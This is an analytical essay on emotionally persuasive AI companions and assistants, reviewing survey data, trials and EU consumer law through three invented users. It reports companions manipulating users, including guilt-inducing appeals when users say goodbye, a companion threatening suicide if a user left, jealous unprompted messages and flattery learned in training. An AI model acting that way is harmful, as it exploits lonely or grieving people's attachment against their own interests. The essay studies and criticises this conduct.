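# Protecting users who do not seek protection from emotionally persuasive AI

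## Why protection often misses the people who need it

Affective AI is AI that reads, expresses or responds to emotion in ways that can build attachment or change what a user does. Some of these systems are companion chatbots, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, whose makers design them to maintain a personal relationship with the user over many sessions. Others are general assistants like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which people open to draft a letter or check a fact and sometimes end up using for company.

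In the 1960s, people told their personal troubles to ELIZA, a very simple conversational program, as though it understood them (Sahandi and Banks, *Self-Expansion Through AI*, 2026). Today's chatbots are far more fluent, store details from earlier conversations and are available at any hour. Many users find this comforting, but some develop emotional dependence, meaning they rely on the AI for emotional support in a way that they find hard to reduce and that harms their lives or relationships. Legislators have started to respond. By the end of July 2026, 16 American states had passed laws on chatbots, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature.

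Most safeguards help only users who notice them, realize the safeguards apply to them, and act on them. The people most at risk are often the least likely to do this.

### Companions and assistants

AIBM (2025), an American institute concerned with boys and men, finds that companions differ most clearly from assistants in their design, because companies build companions to foster attachment and not just engagement. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) also distinguishes them by purpose, but notes that they increasingly run on the same software architecture. JCOTS sees no clear line between them and considers the distinction useless for policy, because the risks come from technology and design features that all these chatbots share.

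Survey evidence favours JCOTS's account of what people use. Sahandi and Banks analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI for social purposes. Asked about their AI companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model and 19.7% a dedicated companion app. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on a survey of 2,028 people. According to JCOTS, only 5% of those who used AI for emotional support had used a product marketed for companionship.

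Attachment can also carry over from one product to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they had begun to see it more as they saw their own companions. Because they all had companions already, the experiment doesn't show whether a newcomer would bond with a generic chatbot as quickly.

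The label "companion" is still somewhat useful. JCOTS cites a test in which companion chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies 22.2% of the time, compared with more than 80% for general-purpose chatbots. A rule for companion products alone would cover the chatbots that did worse in this test, but it would miss most users.

### How many people use them

Survey results on social and emotional uses of AI depend heavily on the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) measures emotional support and companionship separately. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, 2026) counts anyone who had used AI in the past six months for any of seven social or personal purposes, including amusement. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) measures whether people had ever used an AI companion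 such as Replika. Two articles cover surveys of young people: *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports another Pew survey, and *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports one by Gallup.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 10% |
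| Pew Research Center | The same adults | Using a chatbot for companionship | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online, May 2026 | Any of seven social or personal uses | 27% |
| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Ever using an AI companion | 20% |
| Silberling, on Pew | US teenagers | Using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Gault, on Gallup | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

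The American figures for adults are closer than they look. Of Elon's 27%, two thirds had used AI to entertain themselves and only a fifth had turned to it when lonely. A fifth of 27% is about 5% of adults online, which is near Pew's 4% for companionship. (Adding Pew's 10% and 4%, as JCOTS seems to have done to reach 14%, counts twice anyone who does both.)

The British estimate that 20% have tried a companion is probably too high. Enock and Margetts recruited from an online panel on which 92.7% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey they cite, and they warn that their respondents are likely to be more digitally engaged than the country as a whole. Even on that panel, only 7.6% of those who had tried a companion used one daily, or about 1.5% of all respondents.

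On these numbers, regular companionship with AI is still limited to a few adults in a hundred. Emotional use of some kind is more common, particularly among younger adults. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), the share falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over.

### Between a warning and its effect

The usual safeguards on a chatbot include a label stating that it is not a person, a pop-up suggesting a break after a long session, a menu offering a cooler tone, and a link to a crisis line. All of them depend on the user to notice and act, and some users drop out at each step. If, to use invented numbers, half of users notice a warning, half of those think it is about them, and half of those do something, the warning changes the behaviour of one user in eight. People who are isolated, grieving or absorbed in the relationship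 with the chatbot will probably drop out at each step more often than people who are doing fine.

Many people already recognize the risk, so a lack of general awareness is not the main obstacle. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults told Pew in June 2026 that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said the reverse. But in the British survey by Enock and Margetts, the odds of being worried about the risks were only about a third as high for regular users as for other people. Worried people may avoid chatbots, or using chatbots may make people less worried; a single survey cannot show which. Either way, warnings inside the product reach people who are less worried than average.

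Enock and Margetts found that 74.8% of regular users leave the chatbot's tone setting at its default, though most of them presumably have no reason to change it.

Some people do seek protection. In the Elon survey, 20% of those who used AI for social or personal purposes had asked an AI whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent. An AI is an odd place to look for this protection, but these users did look, so the at-risk population cannot consist entirely of people who never think about whether their use is healthy.

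### Three invented people

Callum is 15 and lonely. He gave a false birth year to join a companion app, and most nights he talks to one of its characters until well past midnight. His parents think he is gaming. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others, but Gault notes that the researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

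Raymond is 70, and his wife died four months ago. She used to handle the paperwork, so he started using a general assistant to answer letters from the pension office. Now he talks to it about her most evenings. Surveys would have trouble finding him, because if asked what he uses the chatbot for, he would say letters. He would not appear among the 1% of Americans over 65 who told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which people unintentionally formed relationships like his with ordinary assistants through productivity work.

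Joanne is 41, has a job and friends, and has called a chatbot her partner for two years. She has read the warnings, knows the chatbot is software, and is content.

### Four kinds of non-seeking user

Non-seeking users are people at risk who do not look for, switch on or accept protection. Their reasons differ, and a remedy that addresses one reason can be useless for another.

Some users do not know that there is a risk, or that it applies to them. Raymond is one of them at first. He has no companion app, so a warning on companion apps never reaches him, and he would not recognise himself in it if it did. People may also misjudge their own dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' self-reported dependence on AI did not match some of the standard measures, especially those based on time spent. The measures may be as inaccurate as the self-reports. Either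 way, a message that begins "if you feel dependent" will miss people who score as dependent but do not feel it. Unaware users need information that is delivered where they already are and is specific enough for them to recognise themselves in it.

Others know they have a problem but never act on it. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, described near-daily use while "giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". Users in the same study associated their reliance with stigma, which may be one reason why such people keep quiet. Raymond could join them next month if his daughter remarks on the evenings and he agrees, means to cut down, and doesn't. Another warning wouldn't help, because he would already know about the problem. He would need a step that is easier to take or that happens without him,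 such as a default that already limits late sessions, or a limit that he sets once on a good day and that still holds on a bad one.

Callum, unlike the others, cannot reasonably be expected to protect himself. A 15-year-old may understand a warning and still lack the judgement, authority or money to act on it, and he has a strong motive to hide his age from any system that would restrict him. An adult in an acute crisis may be in the same position for a night. Information and convenient settings do little for either of them. A parent, the provider or the state has to act instead, and must first find out who the user is or what condition they are in. The provider's checks burden every user who undergoes them.

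Some people understand the risk and want the relationship anyway. Joanne, for example, already knows that her chatbot is not human, so a notice saying so would add nothing. Her case is realistic, since Sahandi and Banks found that deep companionship did not require users to attribute a mind to the AI. If her provider made the chatbot less warm by default, she would change it back within a minute. Only measures she cannot undo, such as a fixed cap on hours or a ban on romantic personas, are sure to change her behaviour.

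Protecting Joanne therefore raises a moral question that protecting Callum or Raymond does not. Telling Raymond what is happening, or making it easier for him to do what he already intends, serves his own aims. Deciding for Callum replaces a judgement he is not yet equipped to make, and he may well endorse the decision at 25. Limiting Joanne puts somebody else's idea of a good life above her own, and she bears the loss.

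There is a case for doing it all the same. Her contentment may be partly a product of design. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that frequently expressed needs of their own, so that the users felt responsible for looking after them. A wish that a company has cultivated for profit is weaker evidence of what a person wants than a wish she arrived at by herself. But human partners cultivate wishes too, and there is little sign that most people in Joanne's position are in trouble. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts in a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found no mention of harm in 71% of them, and emotional dependency or addiction in 9.5%. I would not lean hard on the 71%

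Enthusiasts write most of the posts in such a forum, and someone who doesn't mention harm isn't necessarily reporting that there was none.

In practice, the hardest part may be telling Joanne apart from somebody in danger. One respondent in the Elon survey called AI a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Like Joanne, that person knows what the product is and prefers it to the alternatives, and the attraction is that nobody will intervene. Respect for an informed choice is a good reason to leave Joanne alone, but a much weaker one when the choice may itself be a symptom of the crisis.

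### Vulnerable people who seek help, and non-seekers who come to no harm

Being vulnerable is different from not seeking protection. A vulnerable person is easier to influence or harm than most people, and consumer law has its own tests for vulnerability. Raymond's grief makes him vulnerable whether or not he asks for help, and many grieving people do ask, by ringing a friend, seeing a doctor or joining a bereavement group. Some lonely people seek help from the chatbot itself. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experimental work in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard.

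Many people who never look for a safeguard come to no harm. In the Elon survey, 36% of users said they would not miss it at all if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 24% said they would miss it a lot. Even among those who would miss it a lot, there will be people like Joanne.

Rules that treat every widower as helpless or every ignored warning as a danger sign restrict many widowers who are managing well and cover a large part of the public. The people whom protection misses are vulnerable and not seeking help, and none of these surveys measured how many of them there are. Their number may depend on the product. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said that always having the companion to talk to made them more likely to rely on it. In some cases, this may keep lonely people who went to a chatbot for help from seeking support elsewhere.

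## How AI builds emotional attachment, and whom it harms

Attachment theory was first used to explain the bond between infants and their carers, and psychologists now apply it to many kinds of close relationships. An attached person stays close to someone, turns to them for comfort, grieves when they are gone, and feels braver for having them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) finds all four signs among users of companion chatbots, though the evidence for the last is thin. In one survey it describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship, so the typical user of a general assistant is not attached to it.

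### How the bond forms

Much of the detail comes from interviews. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The researchers recruited on social media, in some cases by approaching people who had already posted about their relationships, so the interviews show what these products can do to a user but not how often they do it. At least five of the 16 had their relationship with a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude.

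Emotional attachment starts with availability. A chatbot answers at any hour, while a friend may be asleep or tired of the subject. One interviewee asked her Replika whether she would die alone with her cats. It replied that she would meet plenty of people, "and you have me". She said this changed how she saw the companion, from a tool to something more like a person.

Agreement gives the user a reason to come back. When a woman told her AI companion that she gave up easily, it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. Training helps to explain such replies. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically train models to win people's approval in short, separate exchanges, and that warmth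 and flattery work well for this. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

Memory turns separate conversations into a shared past. When a companion brought up a small detail from days earlier, one woman felt that it genuinely cared about her. The shared past also gives the user something to lose, since a new companion would have to learn it all again. But in a four-week experiment, Kirk and colleagues let only some participants' chatbots draw on earlier chats, and this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them. Memory may matter more after a year of use, or it may matter less than users believe.

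De Freitas argues that when a companion expresses needs of its own, it draws on people's urge to look after anyone who seems distressed, which is separate from their wish to be comforted. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who appears to need them. One interviewee, whose companion was ChatGPT rather than a dedicated app, wrote to it that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.

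Knowing that the companion is software does little to protect users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on Reddit posts in which users who knew this still described guilt, obligation and grief.

Some companions also send messages first. One woman visiting her boyfriend's city got notifications from her Character.AI companion asking where she was and why she was with somebody else. When a companion does this, a user who wants a break has to resist each message as it arrives or find the setting that stops them, rather than just leave the app closed.

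Human relationships can end because people move away, quarrel or die, but an AI companion can go on indefinitely, so the user has to decide to end the relationship. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that this makes leaving harder, and they leave the hypothesis for others to test. Their example is a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion when he was no longer there to talk to it.

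### Appeals when a user tries to leave

When one interviewee wanted to break up with her Character.AI companion, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, which may explain the threat. The experience has left her too scared to try another AI relationship.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how common milder appeals are. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three sets of chat records. The share was higher in longer conversations. They then tested six companion apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye from a preset list, and two coders classified the app's reply.

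The coders found emotional manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none in the replies of Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, so a companion app can evidently respond to a farewell without manipulating the user. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the share across all 1,200 replies is 31%. The abstract's phrase "real farewells" is misleading, because the farewells did not come from human users.

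To test whether such replies work on people, the team had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then told them to say goodbye. The companion answered with a plain farewell or with one of five manipulative replies modelled on those found in the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
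|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demand for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claim to need the user | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |

All five replies kept people in the conversation longer after they said goodbye. The abstract reports up to 14 times more engagement, but the baseline was close to zero because most people who got a plain farewell left. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds. The hint made people curious, and several of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving, and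 43% had been polite about it.

The most common replies in the audit were among the least effective at keeping people talking. If companies had carefully tuned their chatbots' goodbyes for that purpose, the most effective replies should have been common. Some of the clingy replies may simply result from a developer or another user asking the model to play an affectionate character.

In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it can work without an emotional bond. De Freitas predicts that a bond makes such appeals stronger, but this remains open because the participants had only just met their companion and left on the researchers' instructions.

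A further experiment is more relevant to users who do not seek protection. The team showed 1,137 people one of the replies and asked what they would do. Those who saw the hint rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. AI seems to persuade much better openly than by stealth. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved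 it by 21. This suggests that a direct plea to stay, or to pay for a subscription, is more worrying than a slow drift in what the user believes. However, opinions on economic policy may be a poor guide to how people behave towards a companion they love.

### What a few weeks of chatting does

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people (a regression coefficient of −0.02 in both cases). The trial had no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot, so the time of year could account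 for both changes.

People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier (0.03), less sociable (−0.05) and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot (0.10), with more signs of compulsive use (0.04), after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat rather than being assigned a time. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with one person reaching nearly 28.

The randomised parts of the trial had some surprising results. Voice users were less dependent than text users (−0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the expressive one). People assigned personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own (−0.06), though a little lonelier (0.03). Among people who chatted for longer, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence, so Raymond is not necessarily safe if he sticks to pension letters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than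 they seem because they adjust for minutes of use, which the voices themselves increased.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days on either the chatbot Replika or word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game group did in the first two weeks, but that difference had gone by day 21.

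Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up had kept playing, while only 14 of the 65 Replika users had kept using Replika. In this trial, the companion chatbot was less habit-forming than word games. But the participants were paid volunteers, and few of them were probably looking for a companion. The trial is a good test of whether Replika is habit-forming for ordinary adults, but it doesn't show much about how Replika affects Callum.

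Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal workings of a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder by measured amounts, rather than comparing products. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation.

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4. Attachment grew instead. Sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the warm models, and it rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, which psychologists also see in addiction, where people keep seeking something that pleases them less and less. Moderately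 warm models produced more attachment than very warm ones, and the typical model released in 2025 was mildly warm. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

The last two trials are compatible, because sadness and reliance can rise slightly even if most people stop using the app once they are no longer paid to. Neither trial suggests that a few minutes a day does much harm to the average adult.

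### What users gain

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas co-wrote, contains the strongest evidence of benefit. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos or doing nothing did not reduce it. People also underestimated how much the companion would help them. In a week-long study, most of the reduction came on the first day, later sessions did not add to it, and loneliness also fell in the control group. The benefit looks real but short-lived.

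Some longer studies are also encouraging. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion ended with better emotional and general well-being than students without it, and felt more connected to their university. He also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users credited the app with keeping them from suicide. That figure relies on users' own beliefs about what would have happened without the app, but even if only a fraction of them are right, that is a large benefit to weigh against any restriction.

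How good a chatbot looks depends on the alternative. In another trial that De Freitas describes, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had briefly met in person beforehand, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. But for Raymond at eleven at night, the realistic alternative to the chatbot is probably the television rather than a friendly stranger.

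### Lonely users and heavy users

Heavy chatbot users tend to be worse off than light users. Heavy use may be making them unhappy, or unhappiness may be leading them to use chatbots more, and each can reinforce the other. Suppose Callum is lonely because he has just changed schools. Capping his hours with a chatbot would take away a comfort without helping him make friends. If he is lonely because he spends every evening with the chatbot, the same cap might help.

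*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer than any of the trials, surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still be doing so, and to be using them more for companionship. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (standardised coefficient −0.17 for intensity of use), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

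The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness could just as well lead to isolation and then to chatbot use as the other way round. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being after they adjusted for well-being at the start. The indirect effects were small, at about −0.02. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not take part in the second survey.

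The trial by Fang and colleagues has a similar problem, since the people who chose to talk for longer may already have been likely to have a worse month. Participants' loneliness at the start was by far the best predictor of their loneliness at the end (0.88). The trials that controlled exposure used small doses and found little average harm. An experiment that asked randomly chosen heavy users to cut down would do more than another survey to settle whether heavy use causes harm. Until then, heavy use is better evidence that someone may be struggling than of what caused the struggle.

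### A small share of a very large number

Averages can hide harm that falls on a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search over three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives figures for three kinds of risk, each as a share of weekly ChatGPT users and as a share of messages. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the shares of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

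| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |

Of the two suicide figures, the share of users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The 0.15% figure is for a single week, and the share over a year is higher if different people show signs in different weeks.

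All of these numbers are estimates from OpenAI's own classifiers. OpenAI warns that the classifiers flag some people wrongly and that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve. A sign of suicidal intent also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it, because among hundreds of millions of people, many would be suicidal even without a chatbot.

Signs of reliance are far more common among committed users of companion apps. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. It found at least one instance of behaviour such as repeatedly seeking reassurance or deferring to the companion's judgement in 63.2% of the conversations. Visible harm, such as damage to the user's state of mind or relationships, appeared in 12 (10.5%). This gap is a good reason not to treat every sign of reliance as harm.

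The 10.5% and OpenAI's 0.15% are compatible because they describe different groups of users. Nguyen and colleagues read conversations from people who had chosen a companion app and agreed to share their chats, and some of those conversations ran over many sessions. OpenAI counted everyone who opened ChatGPT in a week, including people looking for a recipe.

The rarity of harm also explains how trials can look reassuring while some users are seriously harmed. If about 0.15% of people show heightened attachment, the 78 people who completed the Replika half of Guingrich and Graziano's trial would most likely include none of them, and the 981 in the trial by Fang and colleagues would include one or two. The deaths that have led to lawsuits are even rarer, so no trial of this size could be expected to detect them.

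It is harder to say who these few people are. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found more dependence among people who trusted the AI more (0.13), people who had used companion chatbots before (0.12) and, slightly, older people (0.02). People who attach strongly to others ended up lonelier (0.11). Guingrich and Graziano sorted their Replika users by mental health, loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures, but the 31 more vulnerable users did not report larger effects on their social lives than the other 47. Users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike did report larger effects, mostly good ones, and people who wanted company were more likely to see it that way. With numbers this small, none of these traits would reliably identify who is in danger.

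### Whether harmed users look for help

Neither Fang and colleagues nor Guingrich and Graziano list help-seeking among their outcomes, so their trials cannot show whether participants who did badly turned to a friend or a doctor. OpenAI reports how often its model responded as intended to people in distress, including by pointing them to crisis lines, but not how many of them called one. Donated chats show help-seeking only when users mentioned it to the chatbot.

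The survey by Zhang and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Of the 439 people they reached after a year, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, so quite a few users leave on their own. But those who had used it most intensively at the start were the least likely to have stopped.

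## The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

A law that relies on complaints from harmed users will not protect those who never complain. The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) lets a consumer organisation or a competitor bring a case instead, and a court can stop a practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the company meant harm. But the court still has to decide how people would react to the practice, which varies from person to person.

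Suppose a user says goodnight to a chatbot, and it replies that it will be lonely and that they could talk all night if the user subscribed. Most people would close the app. Callum, the lonely 15-year-old, and Raymond, the widower, might pay. Joanne, who calls her chatbot her partner, might pay gladly and resent anyone who questioned it. Whether the reply is lawful depends largely on whether it is judged by how most people would react or by how users like these three would.

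### The average consumer

The EU normally judges a commercial practice by its likely effect on the average consumer, an imaginary person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Under Article 5(2) of the directive, a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. It must fall short of professional diligence, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest company. It must also be likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Transactional decisions include buying a product, paying for it, keeping it or getting rid of it.

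A judge can work out the average consumer's typical reaction without a survey, because the average consumer is not a statistical average. If a company directs a practice at a particular group, such as children, the judge considers the average member of that group instead.

*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) traces the idea of the average consumer to a 1979 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice favored informing consumers over banning commercial practices. Critics object that this approach protects attentive people to the detriment of weaker ones, and that even attentive people make predictable mistakes.

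An Italian court put the second objection to the Court of Justice. The bank Compass Banca had offered its borrowers insurance against risks unrelated to their loans, with both contracts signed at the same time. Borrowers were free to refuse the insurance, but Italy's competition authority argued that many thought they had to take both. The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. When the bank proposed other remedies, the authority fined it €4.7 million.

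The Court ruled in November 2024 that an average consumer can have cognitive biases, but that the risk of a bias does not make a practice unfair. The practice must be shown to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold.

In the goodbye experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, adults who had only just met their AI companion chatted for longer when it used manipulative replies to keep them from leaving. A regulator might therefore win a case about such replies without showing that anyone was vulnerable. The regulator would find it harder to show that users made a transactional decision, because the participants stayed for a minute or two and bought nothing, and the 2005 definition does not expressly mention continuing to use a free service.

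### The vulnerable group

Article 5(3) of the directive applies when a practice is likely to sway only "a clearly identifiable group of consumers" who are especially vulnerable to the practice or the product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The company must have been able to foresee this vulnerability. The court then judges the practice by its likely effect on the average member of that group, rather than on the average consumer.

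Callum fits this test best. Teenagers are an identifiable group, age is on the list, and a companion app company can foresee that some 15-year-olds will enter a false birth year. The court would consider how an average 15-year-old responds when a friend pleads loneliness. But Callum is lonelier than the average 15-year-old, so even this test may underestimate the effect on him.

Raymond fits less well. He is 70, but he is easy to influence because he is recently bereaved, and the average 70-year-old is not. Grief is not an infirmity in the ordinary sense, and he is not especially credulous. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) reports that scholars disagree about whether the list of causes is exhaustive.

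Raymond may get more help from the directive's rules on aggressive practices. These cover harassment, coercion and undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure a consumer. A court considers whether the company exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement". His wife's death could qualify. However, the company must be aware of the misfortune, and the practice must still be likely to impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Raymond tells his assistant about his wife most evenings, but it is unclear whether that makes the company aware of her death if no employee has read the conversations.

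Joanne isn't in a vulnerable group, so a court would judge her chatbot's plea by its effect on the average consumer. If the plea failed that test, the company would have to stop making it, whatever Joanne thought. She would lose the sales pitch but keep the relationship, which would interfere with her much less than a cap on her hours.

Even for people it covers, Article 5(3) provides limited protection. According to Helberger and colleagues, it only sets the perspective from which a practice is judged. A company does not break the law just by targeting vulnerable people, and it owes them no extra information or care. The directive gives children one firmer protection by banning advertisements that directly urge them to buy. If Callum's app addressed children, a message telling him to subscribe could be unlawful regardless of how he reacted to it.

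### Whether everyone is vulnerable online

Helberger and colleagues argue that vulnerability is the normal condition of consumers online. A digital service can record how each person behaves, try out different designs on different users and keep whichever works best. The company can use this data to build a persuasion profile, which estimates what kinds of influence work best on a particular person. The service can then look for moments when that person is easy to sway, or create them. The paper lists chatbots among its examples because they learn about their users as they adapt to them.

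The argument relies on two distinctions from earlier work on vulnerability. The first is between inherent vulnerability, which comes from being human (the need for company, for example), and situational vulnerability, which comes from circumstances and may pass. The second is between potential and actual vulnerability. Any woman who could become pregnant is potentially vulnerable to dangerous complications in childbirth, but whether a particular pregnant woman is actually in danger depends on things like her health and her access to care. Similarly, everyone is potentially vulnerable to manipulation online, but not equally or all the time.

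Helberger and colleagues start from a broad definition, in which people are vulnerable to the extent that they cannot prevent things that would undermine what matters to them. By this definition even Joanne is vulnerable, because the company can change or withdraw her partner at any time. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) describes a real case in which Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, users mourned as if they had lost a partner, and the company reversed the change. Joanne did not have this vulnerability before she used the chatbot, so a list of personal traits would not reveal it.

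The European Commission accepted in 2016 guidance, which Helberger and colleagues quote, that a consumer can be vulnerable in one situation and not in another. The OECD's *Consumer vulnerability in the digital age* (2023) goes further and finds that most, if not all, consumers may experience vulnerability.

Goanta, in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, replies that "if anyone is vulnerable online, that means nobody is vulnerable". She argues that children, people with addictions and people who struggle with technology will always need more protection, and that a focus on individual circumstances can crowd out rules designed for them. She also doubts that rules based on individual circumstances would work in practice. If a company's duties depend on each user's state of mind, the company cannot know in advance what the law requires, and courts in different countries will decide differently.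 Profiling is also too inaccurate to justify treating individuals differently in law. Transformative Private Law's *Vulnerability* adds that people usually use the term without any way to distinguish degrees of vulnerability or to decide which groups deserve special protection.

These objections are strong when the aim is to decide who should get extra help. A category that includes every ChatGPT user would not help identify the small share who show heightened attachment to it. Helberger and colleagues accept that the risk differs from person to person, but a regulator cannot tell from this whom to protect first.

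The objections are much weaker against rules that apply to everyone. If anyone can be susceptible on a bad night, that is a reason to ban manipulative pleas altogether, which requires no list of vulnerable people. A ban also avoids the uncertainty that worries Goanta, because the company owes every user the same duty.

Goanta would rather start from the *Compass Banca* ruling and expect less diligence of the average consumer. This would help Raymond without anyone having to classify him as vulnerable. But Hinrichs and De Hert read the same ruling as a cautious adjustment, and the ruling still requires proof that the average consumer's behaviour was distorted.

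### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

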